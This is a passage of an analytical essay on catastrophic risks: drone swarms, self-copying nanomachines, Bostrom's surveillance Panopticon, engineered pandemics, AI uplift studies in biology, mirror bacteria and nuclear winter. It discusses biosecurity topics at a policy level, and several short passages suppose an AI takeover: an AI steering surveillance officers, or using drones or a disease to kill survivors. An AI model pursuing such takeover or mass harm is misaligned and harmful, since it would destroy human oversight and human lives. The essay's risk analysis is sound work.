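The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or computer hacking. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who found that nuclear weapons are about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47 rifle, and that heavier weapons need large support teams.

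This is good evidence against a steady increase in danger, but Bostrom worries about a sudden one. Nobody could have predicted the Hiroshima bomb from a chart of bomb sizes drawn in 1940. This record doesn't refute Sotos either. If 180,000 people had been able to end civilisation for the past 30 years, each with a P of 4 in 100 million, there would still have been about an 80 per cent chance that nobody had tried.

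### Drone swarms

Bostrom mentions "vast swarms of killer drones" as a technology that might tempt states to strike first. Supporters of a ban on weapons that choose their own targets argue that a few people could launch thousands of them without needing soldiers who might refuse. Opponents reply that machines might hit the wrong people less often than frightened soldiers do, and that the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a treaty banning weapons that kill without human control.

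Drones could make massacres and coups easier, but extinction would require an enormous number of them. One for every person on Earth would mean 8.2 billion drones, which at $100 each would cost $820 billion, close to what the United States spends on its armed forces in a year. Many would miss, run out of power or fail to reach people indoors, and the attacker would have to transport them to every inhabited place. Drones don't copy themselves, so the attacker would also have to keep the factories running while the world fought back.

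An individual couldn't do this. A state that controlled most of the world's industry might be able to, but it would presumably want to keep its own people alive. An AI that already ran the factories could use drones to hunt survivors, but it would need the factories, not the drones, to expand into space.

### Self-copying nanomachines

Tiny machines that could build copies of themselves atom by atom would avoid the problem of numbers. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler warned that such machines might spread like pollen and turn all living things to dust within days. People came to call this "grey goo". Robert Freitas, who had designed the self-copying starship factory 20 years earlier, worked out the limits in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). The paper considers machines that eat living things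 for their carbon and energy.

Freitas estimates that the smallest plausible machine would contain about 70 million atoms and take at least about 100 seconds to copy itself. All life on Earth contains about 1.1 million billion kilograms of carbon. If nothing slowed the machines, they could turn that carbon into copies of themselves in 76 rounds of copying, or about two hours.

Several things would slow the machines down. If they drifted on the wind from a single place, they would need about a month to cover the planet, although releasing them in many places at once would largely remove this limit. They would also need more sulphur than living things contain, which could make copying up to 41 times slower. Heat is a more basic limit. Freitas assumes that making a kilogram of machines releases about 100 million joules. If the machines worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only 4°C, they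 would take about 20 months to finish. Faster machines would run hotter, so people could notice them sooner.

Freitas concludes that careful monitoring would detect every scenario he examined early enough to stop it. That is reassuring for a process that takes 20 months, but people could do little about one that took two hours, even if its heat made it easy to detect, unless they already had a defence ready. *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (Yudkowsky, 2000), part of an email discussion of the paper, endorsed Hal Finney's objection that a worldwide defence would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable. Simple destructive machines could come first and wipe out the world before anyone had built such a defence.

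But the destructive machines wouldn't be simple either. Freitas thinks they would take a long, deliberate effort to design and would be very unlikely to arise by accident. Bacteria have been copying themselves for billions of years, and none can eat everything. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that nobody has built such a machine and that some scientists doubt anyone can, so the immediate risk is zero.

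A useful nanotechnology industry would not need to build such a machine either. Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004) that tiny machines could make products inside fixed factories without being able to move around, live off natural materials or copy themselves in the wild. They worried more about the ordinary weapons that such factories could produce. Designing the machines this way makes an accident less likely, but somebody could still design a dangerous one on purpose.

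If these machines worked, they could cause extinction, because even people in sealed shelters would eventually need food from a living planet. The machines probably wouldn't spread into space afterwards, because nothing left on Earth could build a rocket. They would also run out of fuel once they had digested the plants and animals, and Freitas calculates that ordinary rock contains far too little energy to keep them going.

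### What protection would cost

Bostrom doubts that better morals would help much against weapons anyone could make. He guesses that halving the number of people willing to use them would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. If the number of willing attackers needed to destroy civilisation could be anything from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, then halving the number of attackers would make a difference in only about 7.5 per cent of cases.

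Restricting access could help more. Governments could check the backgrounds of people in certain laboratories and let only a few closely monitored companies supply made-to-order DNA. In Sotos's formula, cutting the number of people capable of an attack by 90 per cent makes the median survival time ten times as long. But restrictions don't work when the ingredients are everywhere, as in the easy nukes story, and they can slow down valuable medicine. Sotos imagines hospitals that employ a million people to engineer viruses for treating cancer and other diseases. If each of them could end civilisation, keeping the risk to 1 per cent over ten years would require each person's chance of doing so to be no more than one in a billion per year.

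Another approach, which Bostrom calls differential technological development, is to build defences before the weapons they are meant to stop. This avoids the enormous losses that would come from giving up technology altogether. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), by Freitas and Ralph Merkle, argues that a ban on nanotechnology would not stop reckless developers but would slow the responsible ones who would build defences. Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wanted to give up such research, thought a global shield of defensive machines would itself be far too dangerous. The disagreement is partly about whether people can tell in advance which inventions will protect them. They often can. Better air filters, for example, are hard to use as a weapon, but a machine that attacks other machines is easier to misuse.

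Bostrom's most controversial remedy is a surveillance system, a "high-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can send police or a drone. At $140 per person per year, watching 8.2 billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion. Every country would have to take part, because a single state that refused could shelter an attacker capable of killing billions.

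The system would have to be extraordinarily accurate. If 8,200 people wanted to use the weapon and the system caught 99.9 per cent of them, eight would get through. Civilisation could survive the loss of eight cities, but perhaps not eight releases of a germ that could kill billions. If the system also wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 innocent people, it would accuse 8.2 million people, or 1,000 for every real plotter. Bostrom expects that after losing a few great cities, the public would probably accept jailing 100 innocent people for each plotter.

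He says the hypothesis gives a reason for surveillance and global governance, but people must weigh it against strong opposing reasons, so he doesn't recommend building the Panopticon regardless of the dangers. Surveillance could protect tyrants from rebellion and make everyone afraid to be unusual, and a bad world government might never lose power. But he warns against waiting for proof of danger, because the system would take years to build and a discovery might give only days of warning. One compromise is to build the system but keep it mostly switched off, though a future dictator could then use it.

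Hanson objects that extreme cases make bad policy. It is very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that more government might prevent against an unlikely disaster that it might cause, and Bostrom says almost nothing about disasters that government might cause. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe how one could happen. After a major terrorist attack, governments might introduce surveillance everywhere out of real concern for safety, and authoritarians might then use it to take permanent control. The attackers could therefore ruin humanity's prospects without a weapon that could kill everyone.

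In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the dominant approach to studying existential risk rests on values most people don't share and serves elites who help to create the risks. Their criticism matters for the proposed remedy, because very few people would decide how to use surveillance that everyone would have to live under. It doesn't show that Bostrom's hypothesis is false.

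The Panopticon would also make an AI takeover easier. The AI that interpreted the recordings would see everything people did and could decide what the human officers saw. An AI attempting a takeover would otherwise have to build such a system itself.

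## Engineered pandemics and mirror bacteria

An engineered germ would spread by itself, like Drexler's hypothetical nanomachines, but people are much closer to being able to make one. Someone could release it on purpose, or it could escape from a laboratory. It might cause the worst disaster in history, but killing every human being would be far harder.

Suppose a disease infects 90 per cent of people and kills 90 per cent of those it infects. If N is the population, a is the share infected and f is the share of infected people who die, the number of survivors is

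S = N × (1 − a × f)

Here 19 per cent of people survive (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19), or about 1.6 billion, roughly the world's population in 1900.

| Share infected | Share of the infected who die | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1.6 billion |
| 99% | 99% | 163 million |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 16 million |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 1.6 million |

Even the last row leaves twice as many survivors as a disaster that kills 99.99 per cent of people, which Luisa Rodriguez thought fairly unlikely to cause extinction. For only about 8,000 people to survive, the point at which Rodriguez judged extinction more likely than not, the disease would have to infect all but one in two million people and kill all but one in two million of those infected. The worst pandemics on record fall far short of even the first row. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europeans in the fourteenth century, and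 the influenza of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, under 3 per cent of the world's population.

### Who would escape

The formula doesn't account for where the survivors live, and isolated places would have the best chance. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa turned away ships from infected ports, and nobody there died of influenza. In neighbouring Western Samoa, where a ship had landed sick passengers, about a fifth of the population died. The Pacific nation of Tuvalu kept COVID-19 from spreading among its people until November 2022. But remoteness isn't enough if visitors keep coming. The virus reached a Chilean base in Antarctica in December 2020.

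Isolation can also leave a group very vulnerable once a disease arrives. Most of Brazil's indigenous societies died out after contact with Europeans, and imported diseases caused many of the deaths. The groups that still avoid outsiders would be among the safest people during a pandemic, as long as outsiders stayed away.

Frightened people also change their behaviour without waiting for orders. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone records to track visits to 2.25 million American businesses in the spring of 2020. Visits fell by 60 per cent, and legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the drop. A disease that killed nine out of ten patients would presumably frighten people much more. Most city households would have to go out when their food ran low, but people on farms and well-stocked islands could stay isolated for months.

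Some people would probably survive infection because of their genes. If one person in 10,000 were naturally resistant, 820,000 people would live even if everybody caught the disease. There might not be any such people for a disease that hasn't been made yet, but large animal populations have usually contained some resistant individuals. In 1950 Australian scientists released myxomatosis, a viral disease, to get rid of the country's rabbits. At first it killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected, and by a common estimate it cut their number from 600 million to 100 million in two years. Then the virus became milder, the rabbits became more resistant, and their numbers recovered. The rabbits survived a disease spread deliberately to eliminate them, without the quarantines and vaccines that people could use.

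### Species that disease has wiped out

Disease has driven some species to extinction. Two species of rat lived only on Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean. A ship brought black rats there in 1899, and by 1908 both native species had disappeared. Wyatt and colleagues (2008) tested DNA from museum specimens and found a blood parasite of black rats in some native rats collected after the ship arrived, but in none collected before. They had very few early specimens, so this is good circumstantial evidence, but not proof, that introduced disease killed off the native rats.

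Disease rarely drives a species extinct. Smith and colleagues (2006) reviewed 833 recorded extinctions since 1500 and found disease listed as a contributing cause in fewer than 4 per cent. One exception is a species of Polynesian tree snail, whose last members died of a parasite in captivity in 1996. Amphibians have suffered the largest losses from disease. Scheele and colleagues (2019) attributed declines in at least 501 amphibian species to a skin fungus and presumed 90 of those species extinct, though other researchers have questioned how well the records support these totals.

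The comparison with humans holds only in part. Each native rat species lived on a single island of about 135 square kilometres. A disease normally fades as its victims become scarce, which protects the last few, but the black rats carried the parasite without dying out and kept it spreading. The frogs are harder to dismiss because the fungus has wiped out species on several continents, although many of those species also had small ranges. Humans live almost everywhere and can work out how a disease spreads, so they resemble the rabbits more than the native rats, unless a disease could persist indefinitely in something other than people.

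### Why some analysts don't rule out extinction

The RAND researchers who looked for ways an AI could cause extinction couldn't determine whether disease was one of them. One reason for doubt is that humanity's long survival is good evidence only about natural diseases. If these had a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity each century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would be about two in a billion, so the natural risk is probably far lower. This argument is a little weaker than it looks, since only a species that survived can make it. Evolution doesn't favour germs for killing every possible host, but a person might try to design one that would. Nobody has shown that such a germ can be made.

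The arithmetic above also covers only one outbreak. In Sotos's model, attempts to cause outbreaks continue for as long as people can make them. Survivors of the first pandemic might face another, or a war, while living on leftover food. But a population scattered across farms and islands would have few working laboratories, so the attempts would probably stop well before everyone had died.

If a pandemic killed everyone today, machines would soon stop for lack of workers. But an AI that could already run mines and factories could, as part of a takeover, use a disease to kill most people and find the survivors by other means. Without something like this, an ordinary engineered disease looks very unlikely to cause extinction, though nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability.

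### What AI adds

AI could help beginners do what specialists can already do, or help specialists make something that nobody can make now. Most published experiments measure how much AI helps beginners. That help could greatly increase the number of people who might cause a pandemic. But no specialist is known to be able to make a disease that would kill everyone, so raising beginners to a specialist's level wouldn't by itself make extinction possible.

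AI models do very well on written tests. Götting and colleagues (2025) built the Virology Capabilities Test from 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent and beat 94 per cent of the experts.

Beginners can use some of this knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared beginners using AI with beginners using only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The AI models often did better on their own than with a beginner using them, so the beginners weren't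 getting as much help from the models as they could have.

In a trial of laboratory work, however, access to AI did not raise the share of novices who completed the core tasks. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. At random, 77 got access to the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and 76 got the internet alone. They worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks resembling ordinary virus research. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

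With so few successes, the trial could have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The companies' safety filters were off during the trial, so they can't explain the weak result.

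*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) attributes part of the trial's result to bad advice from the AI. Many people had taken the trial as evidence that beginners lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that Aum Shinrikyo also seems to have been short of. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans and their colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. On one task, only 29 of the 77 people in the AI group had a plan that could have worked, and the others often lacked one because the AI had given them wrong advice. Of the 29, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded. The people with sound plans may also have been the most able, so better advice wouldn't necessarily have helped the others do as well. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made the same mistakes.

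*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues more generally that a lack of laboratory experience is a weak safeguard. *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026) reports that AI models now outperform experts on tests of laboratory problem-solving. The 2025 trial is therefore good evidence about 2025 models but rather poor evidence about those of late 2026. Repeating the trial with current models would be more informative than another written test.

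AI companies have treated the danger as possible rather than proven. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than its earlier models because it could no longer rule out that the model could substantially help beginners with weapons, though it hadn't established that it could. OpenAI reasoned similarly in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability. Both companies responded by filtering dangerous requests and watching for misuse.

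Such measures catch some worrying cases. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for biological research that the company found concerning. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic stepped in although no law required it to.

There is less public evidence about how much AI helps specialists. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, writes that scientists have recently used AI to produce novel viruses, and wants governments to build defences before anyone demonstrates a weapon. Producing a new virus shows that AI can contribute to biological design, but not that anyone could design a pandemic, much less one that killed everyone.

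Some scientists think the whole discussion is exaggerated. The virologist Angela Rasmussen, in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (2026), calls the field's scenarios "speculative historical fiction about pathogens" and says that people usually turn to them when they lack evidence. She also objects that AI companies, which have had containment failures, shouldn't lecture virologists, who work under several layers of regulation. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few scientists think existing safeguards are sufficient.

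These critics are right that nobody has caused a pandemic with AI's help and that causing an outbreak takes much more than scoring well on a test. But the trials are about people who would work in secret, and regulating professional virologists does little to stop them.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria, a danger that calculations about ordinary pandemics don't cover. Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" components and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. Mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical, would be made entirely from the opposite forms. Evolution couldn't produce them from existing life, because it proceeds in small steps and would have to reverse all the molecules at once.

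Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, concluded that nobody should make mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. Most of the group had started out sceptical that these bacteria could pose major risks. Some had hoped to create them, and their willingness to argue against their own research plans makes the warning more credible.

Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules. Receptors in the body's first line of defence fit certain molecules that are common in bacteria, but mostly wouldn't fit the mirror versions. The first line of defence also triggers slower, more precise ones, such as antibodies, so its failure would weaken those too. Part of the slower response depends on cutting a germ's proteins into pieces and displaying them to other immune cells. Experiments show that the body has trouble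 cutting up mirror proteins and doesn't reliably make antibodies against them.

Bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. Adamala and colleagues fear that it might not clear mirror bacteria, which could then multiply until they killed their host. The bacteria wouldn't need to be adapted to humans to do this, so the same could happen in a very wide range of animals. Plants and invertebrates also recognise microbes by shape. Researchers know less about their defences, but these seem to have similar gaps.

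Outside the body, viruses and amoebae limit the numbers of ordinary bacteria. These viruses couldn't copy themselves inside a mirror cell, and many of the other predators might be unable to digest one. Mirror bacteria might therefore spread through soil and water like an invasive species, and keep infecting people, crops and livestock from there.

Isolation would then offer much less protection. An island can turn away ships until a human epidemic has passed, but mirror bacteria might persist in the environment forever, and wind, water or birds might carry them to the island. People who escaped infection could still starve if their crops and animals died. Survivors might need filtered air and sealed greenhouses for generations. Their position would be closer to that of the Christmas Island rats, which faced a disease that didn't fade as the rats became rare.

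Even so, the published warning does not predict human extinction. Adamala and colleagues say they can't rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". According to McCarty and Moorhouse's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the 300-page technical report behind the article claims that mirror organisms could drive vulnerable species extinct. Humans are not obviously vulnerable in that sense, because they are numerous and can build shelters. But if the biology is right, mirror bacteria are a more believable cause of human extinction than an ordinary pandemic. As with any other plague, machines would outlast people only if they could already maintain themselves.

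### How soon, and whether the danger is real

Scientists can make some large mirror proteins and long stretches of mirror DNA, but not all the parts of a mirror cell, and nobody has yet assembled even a normal bacterium entirely from non-living parts. Adamala and colleagues thought mirror life was at least a decade away. Two of them gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health, as does RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026). *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates from 10 to 50 years, depending on how many of the steps turn out to be hard. AI could speed up the research, though much of the work is physical.

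One expert consulted for Cara's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026) answered "Not at all", because nobody has come close to making mirror life. That is a fair reason not to expect mirror bacteria next year, but it doesn't address what they would do if they existed. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, makes the more useful objection that nobody knows whether such organisms would be viable or competitive outside a laboratory. Another contributor was "terrified" that an escape would be the end.

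One reason mirror bacteria might not compete well is that many nutrients in the environment have the wrong handedness for them. Adamala and colleagues accept that this would be a disadvantage, but argue that nutrients with no handedness are common enough to support growth in many places, and that freedom from predators might offset the remaining disadvantage.

The immune system may also do better than the warning suggests. Some ordinary bacteria have coatings that contain mirror-form amino acids, and *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* cites a vaccine, based on one such coating, that produced antibodies. It says mammals are therefore "not completely defenseless", but that this kind of response would probably not be enough alone. *Microbial Primer* similarly says that antibodies should in principle be able to bind to mirror molecules, and that a few of the body's chemical defences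 don't depend on handedness, but that it is unclear what would switch them on if the early alarm failed.

Researchers could learn a lot about these disputes by testing mirror molecules on immune cells, without making anything that can reproduce. Until they do, it is reasonable to doubt that mirror bacteria would spread across the planet and still think that nobody should make them to find out. Dockrill reports in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (2026) that the Lancet Commission left mirror life out of its ranking of threats because it was too early to quantify the danger.

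The main argument for creating mirror bacteria is their possible benefits. Speakers at symposia described in *Mirror life at the crossroads* hoped for new drugs and for materials such as mirror silk. Mirror molecules last longer in the body than ordinary ones, which could make them good medicines. But chemists can make individual mirror molecules without a living mirror cell, so medicine would lose relatively little by giving up mirror bacteria.

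### What restrictions have followed

Two writers in Think Global Health knew of nobody still trying to create mirror bacteria, although funders in the European Union, the United States and China had supported such projects as recently as 2019, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026). After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it wouldn't pose severe risks.

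The National Academies in the United States held a workshop on mirror life and published its proceedings in 2026. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that works with the scientists who issued the warning, had requested and sponsored the workshop, so it wasn't a fully independent check on their claims. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing and that further progress could allow a wider range of people to try.

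The firmest rule so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July. It bars federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, and a footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in this category. A scientist or institution that fails to report such research can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy doesn't ban privately funded work, since a ban would need further legislation, and it doesn't restrict most purely computer-based research.

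No government had passed a law against mirror life by September 2026, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), and scientists disagreed about whether a ban was wise at this stage. The wider US policy on high-risk pathogen research has drawn more criticism than the part about mirror organisms. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy's wording is so unclear that it could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, expects it to discourage infectious disease research in general. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) worry that it will leave the United States less prepared for natural outbreaks.

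### Defences and the evidence for them

How to prevent an attack depends on the attacker. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises an analysis suggesting that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that governments mostly have to deter a state. Scharfman and Strahle add defences for when prevention fails: detecting an outbreak, withstanding it and fighting the disease. They warn that AI may improve the means of attack faster than anyone can build physical defences.

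**DNA synthesis screening** is meant to stop dangerous orders before they ship. Companies that make DNA compare orders with known threats and check their customers. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere reported that they had found gaps in screening software and worked with its makers to close them. The improved tools caught about 97 per cent of the test sequences most likely to be dangerous. Screening can therefore still miss threats, and it helps only where companies use it.

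Regulation has lagged behind. The United States set screening requirements for federally funded researchers in 2024, and in May 2025 an executive order told officials to revise or replace them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In January 2026 two senators, one from each party, introduced a screening bill.

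Early detection gives people time to act, but it helps only if governments respond to the warning. From September 2021 to January 2022, a programme at four American airports tested about 16,000 arriving volunteers for COVID-19. It detected one new variant 43 days before anyone else reported it in the United States. Laboratories can also search sewage for genetic material from many germs at once, including unfamiliar ones. For mirror bacteria, *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* proposes a test based on the direction in which light from a sample twists, which mirror molecules would reverse.

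Protective equipment can work very well for one person, but it is harder to protect a whole population. US workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted half-face respirator cuts the particles a wearer breathes in to a tenth, and that a full-face one cuts them to a fiftieth. In a randomised trial covering about 340,000 adults in 600 Bangladeshi villages, handing out free cloth or surgical masks and encouraging people to wear them raised mask-wearing from 13 to 42 per cent and reduced confirmed COVID-19 with symptoms by about 9 per cent. Giving good respirators to the people who run farms, power stations and water supplies would probably do more to prevent a collapse than giving simple masks to everyone.

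Cleaning the air protects people without requiring them to do anything. In a hospital in Lima, researchers piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. Ultraviolet lamps near the ward's ceiling cut the share of animals infected from 35 per cent to 9.5 per cent. Results in everyday settings have been weaker. A randomised trial in four Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no clear reduction in respiratory infections on its main measure, although a further analysis suggested a modest benefit over time. Lamps protect only the rooms they are in, which matters less in a sealed refuge than in a care home with visitors.

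Vaccines are the most powerful defence against a known disease, but they take time to develop. The first COVID-19 vaccines were ready about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year of use. Several governments now aim to have a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even that might be too slow to prevent a terrible death toll, and factories would need healthy workers to make billions of doses. But a vaccine could still arrive in time to protect people in shelters and on islands, whose survival would be enough to prevent extinction.

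Mirror bacteria would be a harder problem. Adamala and colleagues think that mirror-image antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but that nobody could treat the world's soils, forests and wild animals on the scale needed to stop the bacteria from spreading.

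## Nuclear war and the famine after it

The world had more than 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in the 1980s, over five times as many as now, according to *Extinction of the human species*. The United States and Russia hold about 90% of today's warheads. The explosions in a large war could kill hundreds of millions of people. In the worst published model, about 15 times as many would then starve, most of them in countries that no bomb had hit.

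### From burning cities to failed harvests

The flash of a nuclear explosion ignites things kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires by breaking gas pipes and wrecking buildings. If enough fuel burns at once over a wide area with little wind, the fires can merge into a firestorm, a single column of hot air that carries smoke to a great height.

Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. But no rain falls in the stratosphere, the layer above the clouds, so smoke that gets there stays up for years and spreads around the world, as *Public health and nuclear winter* explains. Sunlight also warms the soot, which makes it rise higher. The cooling that follows is called nuclear winter.

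A rough calculation shows how much the amount of soot matters. If M is the mass of soot, A is the Earth's surface area and k is the area of light that each gram blocks, the share of sunlight that gets through is

e^(−kM/A)

If each gram of soot blocks the light falling on about 5 square metres, 5 million tonnes would block about 5 per cent of sunlight and 150 million tonnes would block about 77 per cent.

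Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues (2022) simulated the effects of these amounts of soot, and several in between, with a detailed climate model, then used the results in models of crops and fisheries. With 5 million tonnes, farmland cooled by up to 1.5°C and the main crops yielded 7 per cent fewer calories. With 150 million tonnes, farmland cooled by up to 14.8°C and crop calories fell by about 90 per cent. For comparison, the world was about 5°C cooler than now during the last ice age.

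| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads on cities | Power of each (thousand tons of TNT) | Deaths from explosions | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

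The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan. The last row is a war with targets in the United States, Russia, China, Japan and western Europe. The final column assumes that countries stop trading food, that people eat half the grain now grown for animals, and that each country gives as many people as possible just enough food to survive and gives the rest none.

Trade could greatly change these figures. If the world shared its food equally, wasted none and fed people all the crops that now go to livestock, everyone would have enough even with 47 million tonnes of soot. The 2.5 billion deaths in that row therefore depend on politics as much as on the weather. The model also leaves out hardier crops and foods that grow without sunlight, which could save many people. It leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive fallout and damage to the ozone layer too, all of which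 could raise the death toll.

Hot soot in the stratosphere would destroy ozone, which would let more ultraviolet light reach the ground. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses simulations of the smallest and largest wars to estimate extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia. Researchers disagree about whether a small war would do much damage to the ozone layer. Skin cancer usually kills people late in life, so the extra deaths would add to the suffering but would not threaten the survival of the species.

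### How much soot would rise

It is much less certain whether so much soot would reach the stratosphere. The main dispute concerns the smallest war in the table, in which India and Pakistan each use 50 bombs about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Earlier studies assumed that 5 million tonnes of soot would start out 9 to 13 kilometres up. Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018), at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, simulated the fires instead in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removed it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

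When they put 5 million tonnes of soot at the height earlier studies had assumed, their climate model produced about as much cooling as the others had. The two sides therefore agree on how the climate responds to soot but disagree about the fires that produce it.

Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, traces much of the disagreement to the amount of fuel available to burn. Evidence from the Second World War suggests that a firestorm needs at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre. The Los Alamos team modelled a suburb of Atlanta, which critics including Robock calculated had about 9 kilograms per square metre. They estimated that every South Asian city in the scenario had more than ten times as much. They also objected that the simulated fires lasted only 40 minutes, while real fires had burned for hours, and that the team had left out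 the storm clouds that form over big fires and can lift smoke higher.

The team's *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019) concedes that its simulated fires never became a firestorm and that the clouds need more research. But it argues that a firestorm is unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete. Collapsed concrete can bury the fuel and cut off a fire's air. The historical evidence is inconclusive, since the atomic bomb caused a firestorm in Hiroshima but not in Nagasaki.

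*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), a study from Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, found that the effect on climate depends heavily on how much fuel burns. Simulated fires that burned 10 kilograms per square metre had no effect on the global climate. When 100 fires each burned 160 kilograms per square metre, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The soot blocked sunlight for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations. Better surveys of what would burn in Delhi or Karachi would therefore improve predictions more than another climate model would.

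Smoke from wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose into the stratosphere and stayed there for months, showing that sunlight lifts soot as the models predict. But these fires each put at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest war scenario.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that university scientists tend to find that nuclear war would cause severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. Cooling that severe would make even a successful first strike disastrous for the attacker. The split by employer is a good reason to check the laboratories' assumptions, but a study by Livermore, one of those laboratories, found that intense fires could cool the planet.

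The US Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published in 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. It found the greatest uncertainty in how cities would burn and how people would respond, and it didn't say which side was right. The review did no modelling of its own and left out fallout. It suggested that countries would use about half of their weapons. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number in the last row of the table.

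The United Nations has appointed 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war, including those on the climate, public health and farming. They will report in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Their study will be the UN's first of this kind since 1988.

### Who would be left

The dispute about soot matters a great deal for the death toll, but much less for whether anyone would survive. In the table's worst case, about 1.4 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the study's 2010 data would still have food. Even if everyone killed by the explosions came from that group, a billion people would remain. RAND also found no plausible way for nuclear weapons to kill everyone.

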